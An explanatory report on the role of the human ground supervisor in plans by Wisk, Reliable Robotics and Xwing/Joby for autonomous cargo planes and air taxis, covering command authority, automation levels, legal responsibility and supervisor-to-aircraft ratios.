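# The ground supervisor in plans for autonomous cargo aircraft and uncrewed air taxis

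## The aircraft, the companies and the supervisor's job in outline

An uncrewed aircraft flies with no pilot on board. Small drones have done so for years. Over the past decade, a few American companies have been trying to do the same with larger aircraft, chiefly single-engine cargo planes and electric air taxis for a handful of passengers. Software on these aircraft handles taxiing, takeoff, the route and landing, while a person on the ground watches the flight and is responsible for it. Reliable Robotics and Joby Aviation call this person a "remote pilot", and Wisk uses "multi-vehicle supervisor". The jobs differ as well as the titles, but "supervisor" is used here for all of them.

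Three companies have gone furthest in describing or demonstrating the supervisor's job. Wisk is developing an air taxi. Reliable Robotics automates an existing Cessna cargo plane, as did Xwing until Joby bought its autonomy division in 2024. As of early December 2026, none of them runs a routine commercial service without a pilot on board, so the public record of the supervisor's work consists of plans, simulations and demonstration flights.

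### Why the pilot leaves and a person stays

The main reasons for taking the pilot out of the aircraft are money and a shortage of pilots. NASA's *About Pathfinding for Airspace with Autonomous Vehicles*, a description of the agency's research on remote piloting, cites a forecast that the American fleet of large cargo aircraft will grow through 2044. Cargo carriers already struggle to find pilots, and early retirements during the coronavirus pandemic made that worse. Having one pilot manage several aircraft from the ground could ease the shortage and lower the cost of each flight.

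Carrying a pilot is harder to justify economically in an air taxi because the cabin is so small. Archer Aviation's Midnight, a piloted air taxi in development, carries a pilot and four passengers, so one seat in five brings in no fare. Wisk's aircraft carries four passengers and no pilot. Erick Corona, who heads system and operations integration at Wisk, called safe supervision of multiple flights by one person "paramount to making commercial air taxi operations scalable and affordable" (quoted in *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight*, from the trade publication Aviation International News).

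Moving a pilot from the aircraft to a desk saves some travel and waiting, but each pilot still handles only one flight at a time. The large saving comes only when one supervisor oversees several aircraft at once, and Wisk is aiming for three. Companies therefore have a financial reason to divide a supervisor's attention, and that division causes much of the worry about safety.

The plans keep a human supervisor partly for legal reasons. American aviation rules make a pilot in command directly responsible for a flight and give that pilot the final say over it. Air traffic controllers also work largely by voice, and they expect someone to answer, question an instruction or report a problem. A supervisor is also needed for situations that no engineer anticipated. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on industrial plants and other automated systems, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge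 observed that designers who try to eliminate the human operator still leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The supervisor may therefore have little to do on most days but occasionally face a very hard task.

### How the parts fit together

The basic arrangement has four parts: the aircraft, a control link, a control center and air traffic control. Computers on the aircraft follow a flight plan and operate the engine and control surfaces. The control link, a radio or satellite data connection, sends the aircraft's position and condition to the supervisor's screens in the control center and carries the supervisor's commands to the aircraft. Air traffic controllers work elsewhere and deal with the aircraft much as they deal with any other.

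Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026) describes a remote pilot who is the pilot in command, supervises the flight, updates the flight plan and talks to controllers over the aircraft's standard radios. The aircraft therefore receives a controller's instruction first and relays it to the remote pilot, whose reply returns by the same route. To the controller this should sound like an ordinary radio call, but the remote pilot needs a working connection to the aircraft both to talk to controllers and to command the flight.

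If that connection fails, the aircraft enters a state called lost link and follows procedures its developer programmed beforehand. NASA's researchers consider this a basic requirement because an aircraft with nobody on board must be able to fly on and land safely without help from the ground.

The supervisor also cannot look out of the aircraft's window. Pilots normally have a duty to watch for nearby aircraft and stay well clear of them, so an uncrewed aircraft needs detect and avoid equipment to do this electronically. Some versions use sensors on the aircraft, and others are likely to add ground surveillance to find traffic at low altitude. NASA expects automated hazard detection to also correct the aircraft's course without input from the remote pilot, so that the aircraft stays safe even if the pilot is busy with another flight or responds late.

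Engineers call such an arrangement human-on-the-loop, meaning that the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. In a human-in-the-loop system, the machine waits for a person's approval before it acts. An aircraft that never has to wait for approval gives its supervisor few reasons to stay engaged. The companies differ in how much the supervisor can do when intervening. Wisk's multi-vehicle supervisor, for example, cannot fly the air taxi by hand.

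### The federal program

All three development efforts now run partly through a federal trial called the eIPP. Official documents give its full name as either the eVTOL Integration Pilot Program or the Advanced Air Mobility Integration Pilot Program. An eVTOL is an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically, but the program also includes converted Cessnas. An executive order established the program in June 2025 to let new aircraft operate before they have full certification, according to AIN's *Archer To Acquire Wisk, Insitu, and SkyGrid from Boeing* (2026). In March 2026 the Department of Transportation and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) selected eight projects covering 26 states.

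The program is to last three years and supply the FAA with operating data for certification standards and other rules (Daleo, 2026, *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*). On August 31, the FAA (2026) announced that a fourth company, Elroy Air, had made the program's first remotely piloted test flight, using a hybrid-electric cargo aircraft in Louisiana. Companies in the program can run demonstrations and collect data, but their participation does not mean that the FAA has approved their aircraft or their plans for the supervisor.

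### Where the three companies stand

Many demonstration flights that companies call autonomous carry a safety pilot on board who can take the controls if the automation fails. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the ground supervisor is not the last safeguard. A successful flight with a safety pilot is therefore weaker evidence about remote supervision than the same flight with an empty cockpit.

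**Wisk** began in 2019 as a joint venture between Boeing and the aircraft developer Kitty Hawk, and Boeing took full ownership in 2023. Wisk has applied for FAA certification of its sixth-generation aircraft, the Gen 6. The first prototype flew in December 2025 at Hollister, California, making a vertical takeoff, a hover and stabilized maneuvers, according to Australian Flying's *Wisk Completes First Flight of Generation 6 Autonomous eVTOL* (2026). A second began flying in May 2026. AIN describes the aircraft as pilotless, and its coverage of the test flights mentions no safety pilot. In late October Wisk opened a landing pad at Hollister for further tests. AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026) reports that a Bell 206 helicopter with a pilot on board is to try the pad first. The Gen 6 is to follow with autonomous hovers and then harder maneuvers, in phases that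 run into early 2028. Wisk has been aiming for passenger service by 2030.

Boeing no longer owns Wisk. AIN's *Archer Completes Acquisition of Boeing’s Wisk, Insitu, and SkyGrid* (2026) reports that Archer completed its purchase of Wisk on December 1, 2026, and is folding it into a unit for air taxis and artificial intelligence. Boeing is now Archer's largest shareholder and keeps access to Wisk's autonomy technology. It is unclear how the sale affects the Gen 6. Adam Goldstein, Archer's chief executive, told investors in August that Archer would "deploy and harden the technology on Halo/Thunder first", meaning two uncrewed aircraft it is developing with the defense company Anduril. Air taxis would get the technology later, once the FAA was ready to certify autonomy. Aerospace America noted that Goldstein did not mention the Gen 6 on that call. On December 5, *Archer Aviation Is Laying Off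 20% of Its Workforce* (Ehsan, 2026) reported cuts across the merged company. Wisk and Boeing's concept of operations is the most detailed public description of a supervisor's job at any of the three companies, but they wrote it before these changes, and it may no longer describe what Archer intends to build.

Archer has also inherited a lawsuit that bears on how far a supervisor could rely on the aircraft. A former software engineering manager alleges that Wisk fired her after she reported that its vehicle management software had failed verification steps under DO-178C, the standard the FAA recognizes for aviation software. Wisk declined to comment to AIN, citing the pending case.

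**Reliable Robotics**, founded in 2017, is fitting the Cessna 208 Caravan, which cargo carriers already fly, with an autopilot that works from taxi to parking. It first landed a Caravan automatically in June 2020, as Fortune (2020) reported. On November 21, 2023, it flew one from Hollister with nobody on board. The flight lasted about 12 minutes including taxiing, and the remote pilot, Danah Tommalieh, supervised it from the company's headquarters 50 miles away. Aviation Week also mentions a team of visual observers on the ground and four FAA safety inspectors who attended. The flight showed that one remote pilot with a support team could supervise one Caravan around one airport. At that stage the company presented its system as a supplement to onboard pilots, not yet as a replacement, according to AIN's *Reliable Robotics Flies Cessna Caravan Freighter Without a Pilot on Board* (2023).

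In April 2026 the company disclosed a $160 million funding round at a valuation of nearly $1 billion. DroneXL reports that it is spending the money on evidence for FAA certification, which it publicly aims to get in 2028. Its partner in the federal program is the City of Albuquerque. The U.S. Department of Transportation expected test operations to start in August (*Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Visits Reliable Robotics*, 2026), and the company flew a remotely piloted Caravan at Albuquerque's main airport in mid-October. The FAA did not specify whether that flight carried a safety pilot (Ryan, 2026, *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport*), so the 12-minute flight in 2023 remains the company's clearest public example of a supervisor working with no one on board. Cargo routes from Albuquerque to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado, are still at the planning stage.

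**Xwing** also chose the Caravan. In August 2020 it announced a fully autonomous flight with a pilot on board who could take over. Its autonomy team joined Joby, which is better known for its electric air taxi, in June 2024. Joby now calls the system Superpilot and the converted aircraft the J208. During a military exercise in July 2025, the Caravan flew daily among the Hawaiian islands while its operators worked from a ground station in Guam, nearly 4,000 miles away. A safety pilot was on board for each flight and never had to make a manual input, according to Clouse (2025), in *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise*.

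In September 2026 the aircraft crossed the United States from Concord, California, to the Outer Banks of North Carolina. It covered 3,199 miles with three stops and rerouted around thunderstorms, while supervisors followed it from California and from an Air Force base in South Carolina. Ryan (2026), in *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast*, reports that a safety pilot was again on board and, by Joby's account, again touched nothing. Joby says the system has completed more than 400 flights and 800 automated hours, and that a monitoring pilot rides along for "select operations". This record is good evidence that the automation can handle ordinary flying, including some bad weather, but much weaker evidence about what a supervisor would do after a failure, because smooth flights don't test that.

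### Two hazards of watching a reliable machine

Every one of these companies is working toward long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. People supervise badly in those conditions, and psychologists knew this decades before anyone tried to automate a Caravan. The research describes two broad hazards: supervisors' attention lapses, and the skills they don't use fade. The first hazard goes by two names because attention can lapse for more than one reason.

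Complacency means checking an automated system less than its possible failures warrant, because it has usually worked. For example, a pilot sets the autopilot to level off at a certain altitude, which it has done correctly hundreds of times, and turns to a checklist. This time the setting is wrong, and the pilot does not see the aircraft climb through the altitude. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments and found complacency in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not remove it. They also found that it appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and a supervisor with three aircraft has competing tasks by design. Looking less often at something that seldom fails is a reasonable way to use limited attention until it does fail, so complacency is not the same as laziness.

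The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's detection of rare signals as time on watch goes on. A long wait is enough to cause it, even without misplaced trust or a second task. Norman Mackworth investigated it for Britain's Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing the faint traces of submarines on long patrols. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and report the occasional double step. They began to miss more double steps within the first half hour. The result does not transfer directly to a ground supervisor, whose screens show far more than Mackworth's clock and whose alarms can do some of the detecting, but spending a shift waiting for a rare warning is a similar task.

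Skill decay is the loss of a trained ability through lack of use. On a normal airline trip, for example, the autopilot does most of the flying, and a pilot may steer by hand for only a few minutes after takeoff and before landing. Concerned about skill decay, the FAA issued a safety alert in 2013 urging airlines to give their pilots more hand-flying. Bainbridge had explained the danger in 1983. An operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, and so needs more skill than ordinary operation requires, despite having had less practice. A multi-vehicle supervisor never steers the aircraft, so the skills at risk are working out what has failed, choosing where the aircraft should land, and explaining the situation to a controller while two other flights carry on.

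## What the supervisor may command and what the aircraft decides

A supervisor can give only the commands that the workstation offers, even after working out what is wrong with an aircraft. Wisk, Xwing and Reliable Robotics chose different sets of commands. Wisk's set is the best documented because the company wrote a concept of operations with Boeing, which describes how its aircraft, staff and procedures will work together.

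The second version of Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023) covers air taxi flights in the United States from about 2028 to 2032. The aircraft carry four to six passengers over 30 to 60 nautical miles in half an hour or less, cruising at 1,200 to 4,000 feet above the ground. In this version, Boeing and Wisk moved to procedures that work with existing air traffic control systems, so the supervisor has to deal with controllers much as a pilot does.

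### One flight, from acceptance to release

A fleet manager, not the supervisor, plans the flight, as a dispatcher would at an airline. The manager uses demand forecasts to draw up a mission intent for each flight, which includes a path with times along it, the expected battery use and reserves, alternate landing sites, and reserved pads at both ends. The manager files a flight plan with air traffic control, and an outside company sets aside radio frequencies for the control link. Shortly before departure, the manager adds the latest weather and checks the plan again for conflicts.

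The mission intent reaches the supervisor only at this point, who reviews what Boeing and Wisk call "the main details" and accepts or rejects it. On accepting it, the supervisor becomes legally responsible for the operation and safety of the aircraft and has the final say over changes to the plan, including those proposed by others. The supervisor then uploads the mission intent to the aircraft. Boeing and Wisk do not say how long a supervisor has to decide, or what happens to the flight after a rejection.

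Passengers board at a vertiport, a landing site for air taxis. A ground crew there loads the aircraft, checks the batteries and the weight and balance, and decides whether it is fit to fly. The aircraft cannot taxi under its own power, so the crew tows it to the pad after the supervisor arranges the move with the vertiport's manager. The supervisor asks air traffic control for clearance to take off and fly the whole route, and checks that the outside services along the way are available.

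After receiving the clearance, the supervisor sends a signal that authorizes takeoff. The aircraft then takes off by itself at some point within its time window, so the signal is more a permission than a launch command. If it misses the window, the fleet manager, the vertiport manager and the controllers agree on a new time, and the supervisor updates the mission intent.

During the cruise, the supervisor monitors a display showing aircraft positions, weather, landing-pad reservations and warnings of cyberattack. Boeing and Wisk want air taxis to use dedicated routes that keep clear of other traffic, so that controllers rarely need to step in. When the aircraft passes from one controller's area to the next, a partly automated check-in confirms that the two sides are in contact. Unless the controller says otherwise, the aircraft continues under its original clearance. Controllers can still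 order a change of path or speed, which the supervisor must pass on to the aircraft. The supervisor can also request a change, but neither should happen often. A Wisk executive told Aviation Week that these supervisors would likely "not be doing much at all".

Before landing, the supervisor, the vertiport manager and the controller confirm that the landing plan still holds, that the pad is free and that no unexpected traffic is approaching. If the clearance does not come, the supervisor decides whether the aircraft waits in a holding pattern, takes a later landing slot or diverts to another vertiport. This is the most open choice in the normal sequence, but the supervisor must make it quickly because an electric aircraft has little energy to spare for hovering or detours.

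When the way is clear, the supervisor runs a final system check and starts the landing. The aircraft lands itself, senses touchdown and switches off its motors. The supervisor alerts the ground crew, confirms with them that the aircraft is safe to approach, and sees that air traffic control closes the flight plan. After a final report goes to the fleet manager, the supervisor drops the control link, which ends the supervisor's responsibility for that aircraft.

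### Which commands the supervisor has, and where they stop

Most changes to a Wisk flight are revisions to its mission intent. If there is time, the fleet manager prepares the revision and coordinates it with air traffic control, and the supervisor approves and uploads it. A supervisor who sees a hazard ahead can also change the route, but only by choosing from a stored database of routes, whereas a pilot could turn toward any clear airspace.

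When a controller's instruction can't wait for a new plan, the supervisor can command a heading and an altitude directly, much as an airline pilot turns a knob on the autopilot panel. If a controller wants the air taxi to turn due east and climb to 3,000 feet, the supervisor enters 090 degrees and 3,000 feet, and the aircraft works out the bank angle and the power. Boeing and Wisk expect this to be rare, and they suggest that a supervisor doing it may need to watch fewer aircraft.

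Wisk's *Creating a New Role in Aviation*, an article from November 2023, adds two commands that matter more when a flight goes badly. The supervisor can send the aircraft to another landing site if the planned one is unavailable, and can order an immediate precautionary landing. In both cases, the aircraft flies itself after the supervisor makes the decision. Passengers have a help button that connects them to a hospitality worker on the ground, and they can also use it to start an emergency procedure.

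The workstation has no stick or rudder pedals, and Wisk states that the supervisor cannot take over and fly the aircraft remotely. This is a design choice that applies to every supervisor, so an experienced airline captain would have the same commands as anyone else.

The supervisor also does not approve last-second maneuvers to avoid a collision, because a near miss can leave too few seconds to ask the ground first. When detect and avoid equipment predicts a near miss, it produces a resolution advisory, an urgent instruction to get out of the way. Pilots carry out this instruction on most airliners, but on Wisk's aircraft the onboard automation does so at once. The aircraft may then return to its course automatically or on the supervisor's command.

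If the link is lost, the supervisor loses any remaining power over the aircraft, which then follows procedures the supervisor can't override. One summary of the job by Boeing and Wisk is too broad in giving supervisors authority to override the aircraft's actions "throughout flight", because they list exceptions elsewhere in the same document.

### Three levels of automation

Boeing and Wisk classify the aircraft's functions by how much human involvement each allows. Their three terms look alike, and their order is easy to get backwards.

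Human-within-the-loop automation follows a fixed sequence of tasks. A person must start it and supervise it directly, and can interrupt it. Flying the planned route is an example, since the path is set before takeoff and the aircraft starts along it on the supervisor's authorization.

Human-on-the-loop automation selects from a finite list of tasks to reach a goal without direct supervision, though a person may intervene. Emergency navigation falls into this category. If the battery drains faster than forecast, for example, the software can select the best landing site within reach, and a supervisor with a working link can choose a different one.

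In this scheme, human-over-the-loop automation selects its own course of action, and a person can watch but not intervene, even though "over" suggests command. Keeping the aircraft stable is one function automated this way. If a gust tips the air taxi on its approach, the flight control computers correct the tilt, and the supervisor has no way to affect the correction.

A person is most closely involved in the routine part of the flight, and the software has more discretion once something has gone wrong. This roughly reverses the usual picture, in which machines do the dull work and people take the hard cases. The arrangement makes sense for an aircraft with nobody on board because planners can settle a routine flight in advance, whereas an emergency may require a fast choice when the link has failed.

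Boeing and Wisk do not apply the scheme consistently, though. Their assumptions about the aircraft say that a supervisor will be able to intervene when it avoids a hazard but will not have to. A later passage on the onboard mission computer places collision avoidance, the avoidance of obstacles on the landing pad, and spacing behind other aircraft "over-the-loop", which by their own definition rules out intervention. They also place ordinary navigation "within" the loop in one passage and "on" it in another. This may just be loose drafting in a wide-ranging document, but it leaves unclear whether a supervisor could cancel a mistaken swerve, which matters if the supervisor is legally responsible for the flight.

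### Xwing's supervisor, and what Joby has changed

*Autonomous aircraft* (Paul and Murphy, 2024), published on Xwing's website three months before Joby bought the company's autonomy division, describes a similar job. The remote supervisor monitors the flight from a control center, speaks to controllers, ground crews and other pilots on the aircraft's behalf, and sends the aircraft instructions as needed, but cannot work the flight controls. Paul and Murphy stress that the system is not meant for remotely piloted aircraft, which a person on the ground flies with a stick.

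The software handles stabilization, the flight path and the engine, as an ordinary autopilot might. It also avoids hazards, replans the mission and responds to emergencies. Paul and Murphy write that the aircraft can finish its mission without a person, and that the link to the ground adds flexibility and the supervisor's knowledge of the situation. In an Air Force exercise they cite from early 2024, the Caravan flew more than 2,800 miles on autonomous missions in about a week while its supervisor stayed at an airport in Sacramento. The missions were on demand and involved eight airports, only two of which Xwing had landed at before. Sending instructions without hand control was evidently enough for those missions, though Paul and Murphy report no failure that would have tested it.

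The best public firsthand account of such a supervisor at work is Weitering's *Human in the Loop*. Weitering watched a demonstration in 2022, first from the cockpit and then from the control room, which Xwing had set up in a trailer at Yolo County Airport, west of Sacramento. A safety pilot was on board. The Caravan taxied toward the runway, recognized the painted line where aircraft must hold, and stopped to wait for clearance. At a larger airport, a control tower would have given clearance. This airport has no tower, so Craig Milliard, Xwing's flight test operations manager, checked the local traffic and gave clearance from the trailer.

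While the Caravan was flying a circuit of the airport, another aircraft began taking off from the runway below. Milliard pressed two buttons to command a "right 360", and the Caravan flew a full circle to the right, which gave the other aircraft room to depart. The Caravan then returned to its planned path and landed, without Milliard steering at any point. Xwing's engineers had anticipated that a supervisor would sometimes need to delay an aircraft in the circuit, so they had automated the maneuver.

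That episode shows the supervisor's commands at their best, because a person noticed a conflict, understood it and resolved it in a moment. But the method depends on engineers anticipating what a supervisor will need. They provided the two buttons because aircraft often have to circle to make room at a small airport, and a supervisor with a need they hadn't foreseen would have to make do with the nearest available command. Xwing told Weitering that the software could detect and avoid other aircraft automatically, but every change to the flight path that day came from the ground. Milliard was using judgment to do some of the work that the finished product should do by itself.

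Since buying Xwing, Joby has changed the supervisor's title and legal description more clearly than it has changed the work. In 2024, Flying's *Joby Acquires Autonomous Flight Developer Xwing* described a system meant to change "the role and location of the pilot" by allowing supervision from the ground. Joby's announcement of its 2026 tour called the person a remote pilot who is the pilot in command, but the tasks it listed, updating the flight plan and talking to controllers, are much the same as those Paul and Murphy listed. Clouse likewise reported that the Caravan received updated flight plans mid-mission over Hawaii in 2025.

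Joby does not appear to have published a list of powers as specific as Xwing's. It has neither publicly repeated nor withdrawn Xwing's statement that the supervisor cannot work the flight controls. Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026) refers to "remote supervision" from as far as 2,323 miles away. Joby does not say whether the software or a supervisor proposed the new routes around the thunderstorms. This matters for judging the supervisor's job, because choosing a route around a line of storms is skilled work, while approving one that a computer has drawn is a different, easier task.

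### Reliable Robotics' remote pilot

Reliable Robotics calls its ground supervisor a "pilot". In an interview with Buonocore in *Historic Aviation Milestone Reached Near Silicon Valley*, the company's chief executive, Robert Rose, compared the remote pilot's work to that of a modern jet's crew, who enter the route into a computer called the flight management system. Reliable Robotics built its own version, which also covers taxi, takeoff and landing. The remote pilot enters waypoints, which are positions along the route, and the speed for each one. The aircraft then flies the route.

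Reliable Robotics differs most clearly from Wisk in who plans the flight. Wisk's supervisor accepts or rejects a finished mission intent from a fleet manager, while Reliable Robotics' remote pilot programs the flight. NASA worked with the company on flight tests at Hollister and pictured the remote pilot Danah Tommalieh entering a flight plan at the control center before directing the Caravan along pre-approved paths, with a safety pilot on board. Reliable Robotics (2021) announced that in earlier tests the remote pilot instructed the aircraft to taxi, take off, maneuver over a populated area and land. Someone who enters a route probably understands it better than someone who reviews the main details of another person's plan, although nobody has published a test of this for these systems.

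Rose wants the remote pilot to sound like any other pilot on the radio. The remote pilot wears a headset and presses a push-to-talk button, and the aircraft relays the conversation in both directions, as Joby's aircraft does. A screen shows where other aircraft are. Rose said you can talk over the radio "as if you were in the plane". He also said a remote pilot has an advantage over one on board, because a remote pilot can telephone air traffic control if the radio fails and, having programmed the flight, can give the controller exact times and altitudes for the aircraft's next moves.

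Reliable Robotics's plans for traffic avoidance are less clear. At Hollister, NASA tested a ground radar that sent its data to the remote pilot, so that the pilot would have the information needed to stay clear of other aircraft in future operations. This suggests that the pilot would have a more active role in routine separation than Wisk plans. The test shows little about the last seconds before a possible collision. Reliable Robotics (2026) intends the automated Caravan to fly in every class of airspace under instrument flight rules (flying by instruments with air traffic control's clearance), so the remote pilot will have to work with controllers at busy airports as well as quiet ones.

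The table compares the public descriptions. "Not stated" means that the company's public material on the job does not settle the point; it does not mean "no".

| Power or duty | Wisk (2023 plan) | Xwing, now Joby | Reliable Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flight | Accepts or rejects a plan that the fleet manager wrote | Not stated | Enters the flight plan |
| Takeoff | Sends an authorization; the aircraft picks the moment within a window | Gave the clearance at an airport without a tower (2022) | Instructs the aircraft to take off |
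| Changing the route | Yes, from stored routes or by approving a new plan | Yes, by instruction or an updated flight plan | Programs waypoints and speeds; process for changes in flight not stated |
| Direct heading and altitude commands | Yes, mainly to follow controllers' instructions | Prepared maneuvers such as the "right 360"; otherwise not stated | Not stated |
| Sending the aircraft to another landing site | Yes | Not stated as a separate command | Not stated as a separate command |
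| Ordering an immediate landing | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Flying by hand | No | No, according to Xwing in 2024; Joby has not restated it | Not stated; Rose describes only a flight management system |
| Approving urgent collision avoidance | No; the aircraft acts at once | Software is meant to avoid hazards itself; a person made the changes in the 2022 demonstration | Not stated |
| Talking to air traffic control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
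| Formal position | Legally responsible, but "will not function as a remote pilot" | Pilot in command, according to Joby | Remote pilot |

### Responsible for the flight, but unable to fly it

Boeing and Wisk write that the supervisor "will not function as a remote pilot" because automation will do the piloting, yet the supervisor accepts legal responsibility for the flight. Their table of how air taxi operations should develop also lists the multi-vehicle supervisor in the row headed "Pilot", after the pilot on board. The companies expect each flight to be able to meet the existing instrument rules' definition of a pilot and a pilot's responsibilities.

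These statements are compatible if "pilot" can mean either the person who works the controls or the pilot in command, which is a legal role. An airline captain who lets the first officer fly the landing is still the pilot in command. Wisk automates the flying and gives the legal role, or something very close to it, to a person on the ground.

In the United States, 14 CFR 91.3 makes the pilot in command directly responsible for a flight and gives that pilot the final say over it. In an in-flight emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may deviate from the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires. The pilot must then send the FAA a written report of the deviation if it asks for one.

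The rule pairs responsibility with authority, but Wisk's supervisor has fuller responsibility than authority. During lost link, the supervisor still has duties, such as telling air traffic control what has happened, but can't command the aircraft. Boeing and Wisk hold the supervisor responsible through every phase of flight and make no exception for a failed link. Responsibility ends when the supervisor drops the link after landing.

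Two neighboring rules fit the supervisor's role just as loosely. One requires a pilot in command to become familiar with all available information about a flight before it begins. Boeing and Wisk quote that rule and put the information into the mission intent, but in their step-by-step account the supervisor reviews only the main details. The other rule makes the pilot in command responsible for determining that the aircraft is in a safe condition to fly. A supervisor miles from the vertiport can't inspect the aircraft in person, so Boeing and Wisk sensibly give that decision to trained ground staff. The supervisor is still responsible for the flight, although a fleet manager planned it, a ground crew inspected the aircraft, and software flies it.

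The objection is that blame may then fall on somebody who had little control. After an accident, investigators and lawyers will find a named person who accepted the flight, and arguing that this person should have noticed something is easier than tracing a fault through layers of software. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in Elish's account the human in an automated system similarly absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

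In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver behind the wheel. Prosecutors did not criminally charge Uber, but the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The comparison with air taxis is imperfect, mainly because Vasquez had a brake pedal and a steering wheel, while Wisk's supervisor would have neither. That difference makes the objection stronger for air taxis.

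Wisk and Boeing do not answer this objection directly in the two documents that describe the role most fully, but parts of their case for the role serve as a reply. Wisk points out that machines took over the work of the navigators and flight engineers that airliners once carried, and that computers now perform about 93% of the functions on a commercial airliner. Captains already answer for much that they don't do by hand. Some already fly within limits that they can't easily exceed, since the flight computers on a modern Airbus normally block a bank beyond a set angle. But a captain can disconnect the autopilot when it does something strange, and Wisk's supervisor has no equivalent option.

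Wisk also divides the work according to what suits people, giving the aircraft the frequent and urgent tasks so that the supervisor can concentrate on rarer and more complex ones. This is a decent argument against adding a stick and pedals, because hand-flying over a delayed link after months without practice could easily make an emergency worse. But it does not justify giving the supervisor the same responsibility as someone with more control.

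The right to reject a flight is perhaps the strongest reply, because no supervisor has to take responsibility for a plan that looks unsafe. But the value of that right depends on whether the supervisor has time to use it. If three air taxis each depart once an hour, their supervisor will accept 24 mission intents in an eight-hour shift while also watching the flights already in the air. Under those conditions, the review could become a formality, but the supervisor's signature would still carry the same legal weight.

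Rose, speaking for Reliable Robotics, says some decisions should belong to a person. "If you have to choose between two bad things," Rose told Buonocore, "you will want a human being involved in that decision." This argument fits a remote pilot who programmed the flight better than it fits a supervisor who accepted one. It fits Joby's remote pilot less well than the title suggests because, if Xwing's limits still apply, Joby's pilot in command cannot fly the aircraft by hand. Wisk has the same problem, though Joby's title for the role is more traditional.

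Boeing and Wisk also acknowledge that flight rules written around pilots will need to change, and they say that supervision of several aircraft must first prove at least as safe as piloted flight. Testifying for Wisk before a House committee, Painter (2025) urged Congress to prioritize a regulatory framework for autonomy. Wisk also hopes that its simulator work with NASA will eventually support "automated flight rules" (AIN, 2026). Better rules and a good safety record would make accidents rarer, but they would not settle who is responsible for those that still happen.

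A fairer division could make the supervisor responsible for accepting the flight, authorizing takeoff and giving or withholding commands, and make the operator and the manufacturer responsible for stability, collision avoidance and everything the aircraft does during lost link. Aviation law already divides responsibility in some cases. American airline rules make the captain and the dispatcher jointly responsible for planning and releasing a flight, and charter operators must keep operational control of their flights, so a supervisor would not bear sole responsibility after an accident. Boeing and Wisk moved toward such a division when they gave the airworthiness decision to the ground crew, but they have not published a similar division for the software's decisions.

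## How many aircraft one supervisor oversees

Of the three companies, only Wisk appears to have said publicly how many aircraft each supervisor should oversee. Its figure is up to three, a ratio of 1:3, from the start of passenger service. A supervisor who accepts three flights is responsible for all of them at once. Xwing promised a large gain in productivity but gave no ratio, and Reliable Robotics has shown one remote pilot working with one aircraft.

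### How firm the figures are

Jonathan Lovegren, Wisk's chief of autonomy and airspace integration, told Aviation Week that the company would begin with three aircraft per supervisor and later move to five, eight, or ten or more. Boeing and Wisk are less specific about the later stages in their concept of operations, where they expect up to three aircraft per supervisor at first, then an average of three as new automated flight rules come in, and eventually "many". Under an average of three, one supervisor could exceed the initial limit by watching five aircraft while another watches one.

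At the start, one supervisor would oversee at most three aircraft. A footnote in the concept of operations describes the ratio as "context specific" and gives 1:1, 1:2 and 1:3 as examples. The choice will depend on human factors studies, safety limits, regulators' approvals and the operator's own specifications. Wisk's plan would therefore allow it to open at 1:3 in one city and at 1:1 in another.

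The ratio has had little testing so far. Wisk (2026) announced in July that it had tested 1:3 with NASA for the first time, in simulation. Weitering (2026) noted in *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous Flight* that the company did not say when real flights might follow. Wisk had two Gen 6 prototypes flying at the time, so a full test in the air would need a third aircraft or a simulated one. The rules are another obstacle. According to Flying Magazine's *NASA, Boeing's Wisk Aero Make Self-Flying Aircraft Breakthrough* (2026), the FAA makes only limited exceptions for flying several small drones at once, let alone passenger aircraft.

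In 2020 Xwing said its model would triple "aircraft operator utilization" and cut costs by 20 to 30 percent, Robotics & Automation News reported. Its founder, Marc Piette, spoke of remote operators "supervising fleets". Tripled utilization doesn't necessarily mean that one person would supervise three aircraft at once. A cargo pilot might fly for an hour in the morning, wait all day at a small airport, and fly an hour back in the evening. A ground supervisor who oversaw six such flights one after another would do three times the work without ever having two aircraft in the air.

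Neither Xwing nor Joby appears to have published a ratio of aircraft to supervisors. When Joby's Caravan crossed the country in September 2026, supervisors at two sites followed that single aircraft, so the trip provides no evidence about whether one person can oversee several.

Reliable Robotics has not given a public figure either, as far as its testimony, interviews and announcements show. One remote pilot directed one Caravan in the 2021 tests it announced and in its 2023 flight with nobody on board. Rose (2025), in *Statement of Robert W. Rose*, told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that the company's airline, which flies six Caravans, would begin remotely piloted cargo flights within two years. He did not say how many of the six a pilot would oversee. An article from NBAA, the business aviation association, repeats Wisk's "up to three" but gives no number for Reliable Robotics.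 The company may well have an undisclosed target. Rose promoted the system to Congress mainly as a way to prevent accidents, an argument that doesn't depend on how many aircraft each pilot oversees.

### What 1:3 depends on

Boeing and Wisk list the arrangements that would allow one supervisor to handle three air taxis:

- The taxis follow fixed, published routes and keep their own spacing behind one another. Where two routes merge, they adjust their timing so that they arrive in order.
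- Letters of agreement between the operator and local air traffic control facilities settle these procedures in advance.
- Supervisors and controllers talk less, because the agreements and a clearance for the whole route replace many routine calls.
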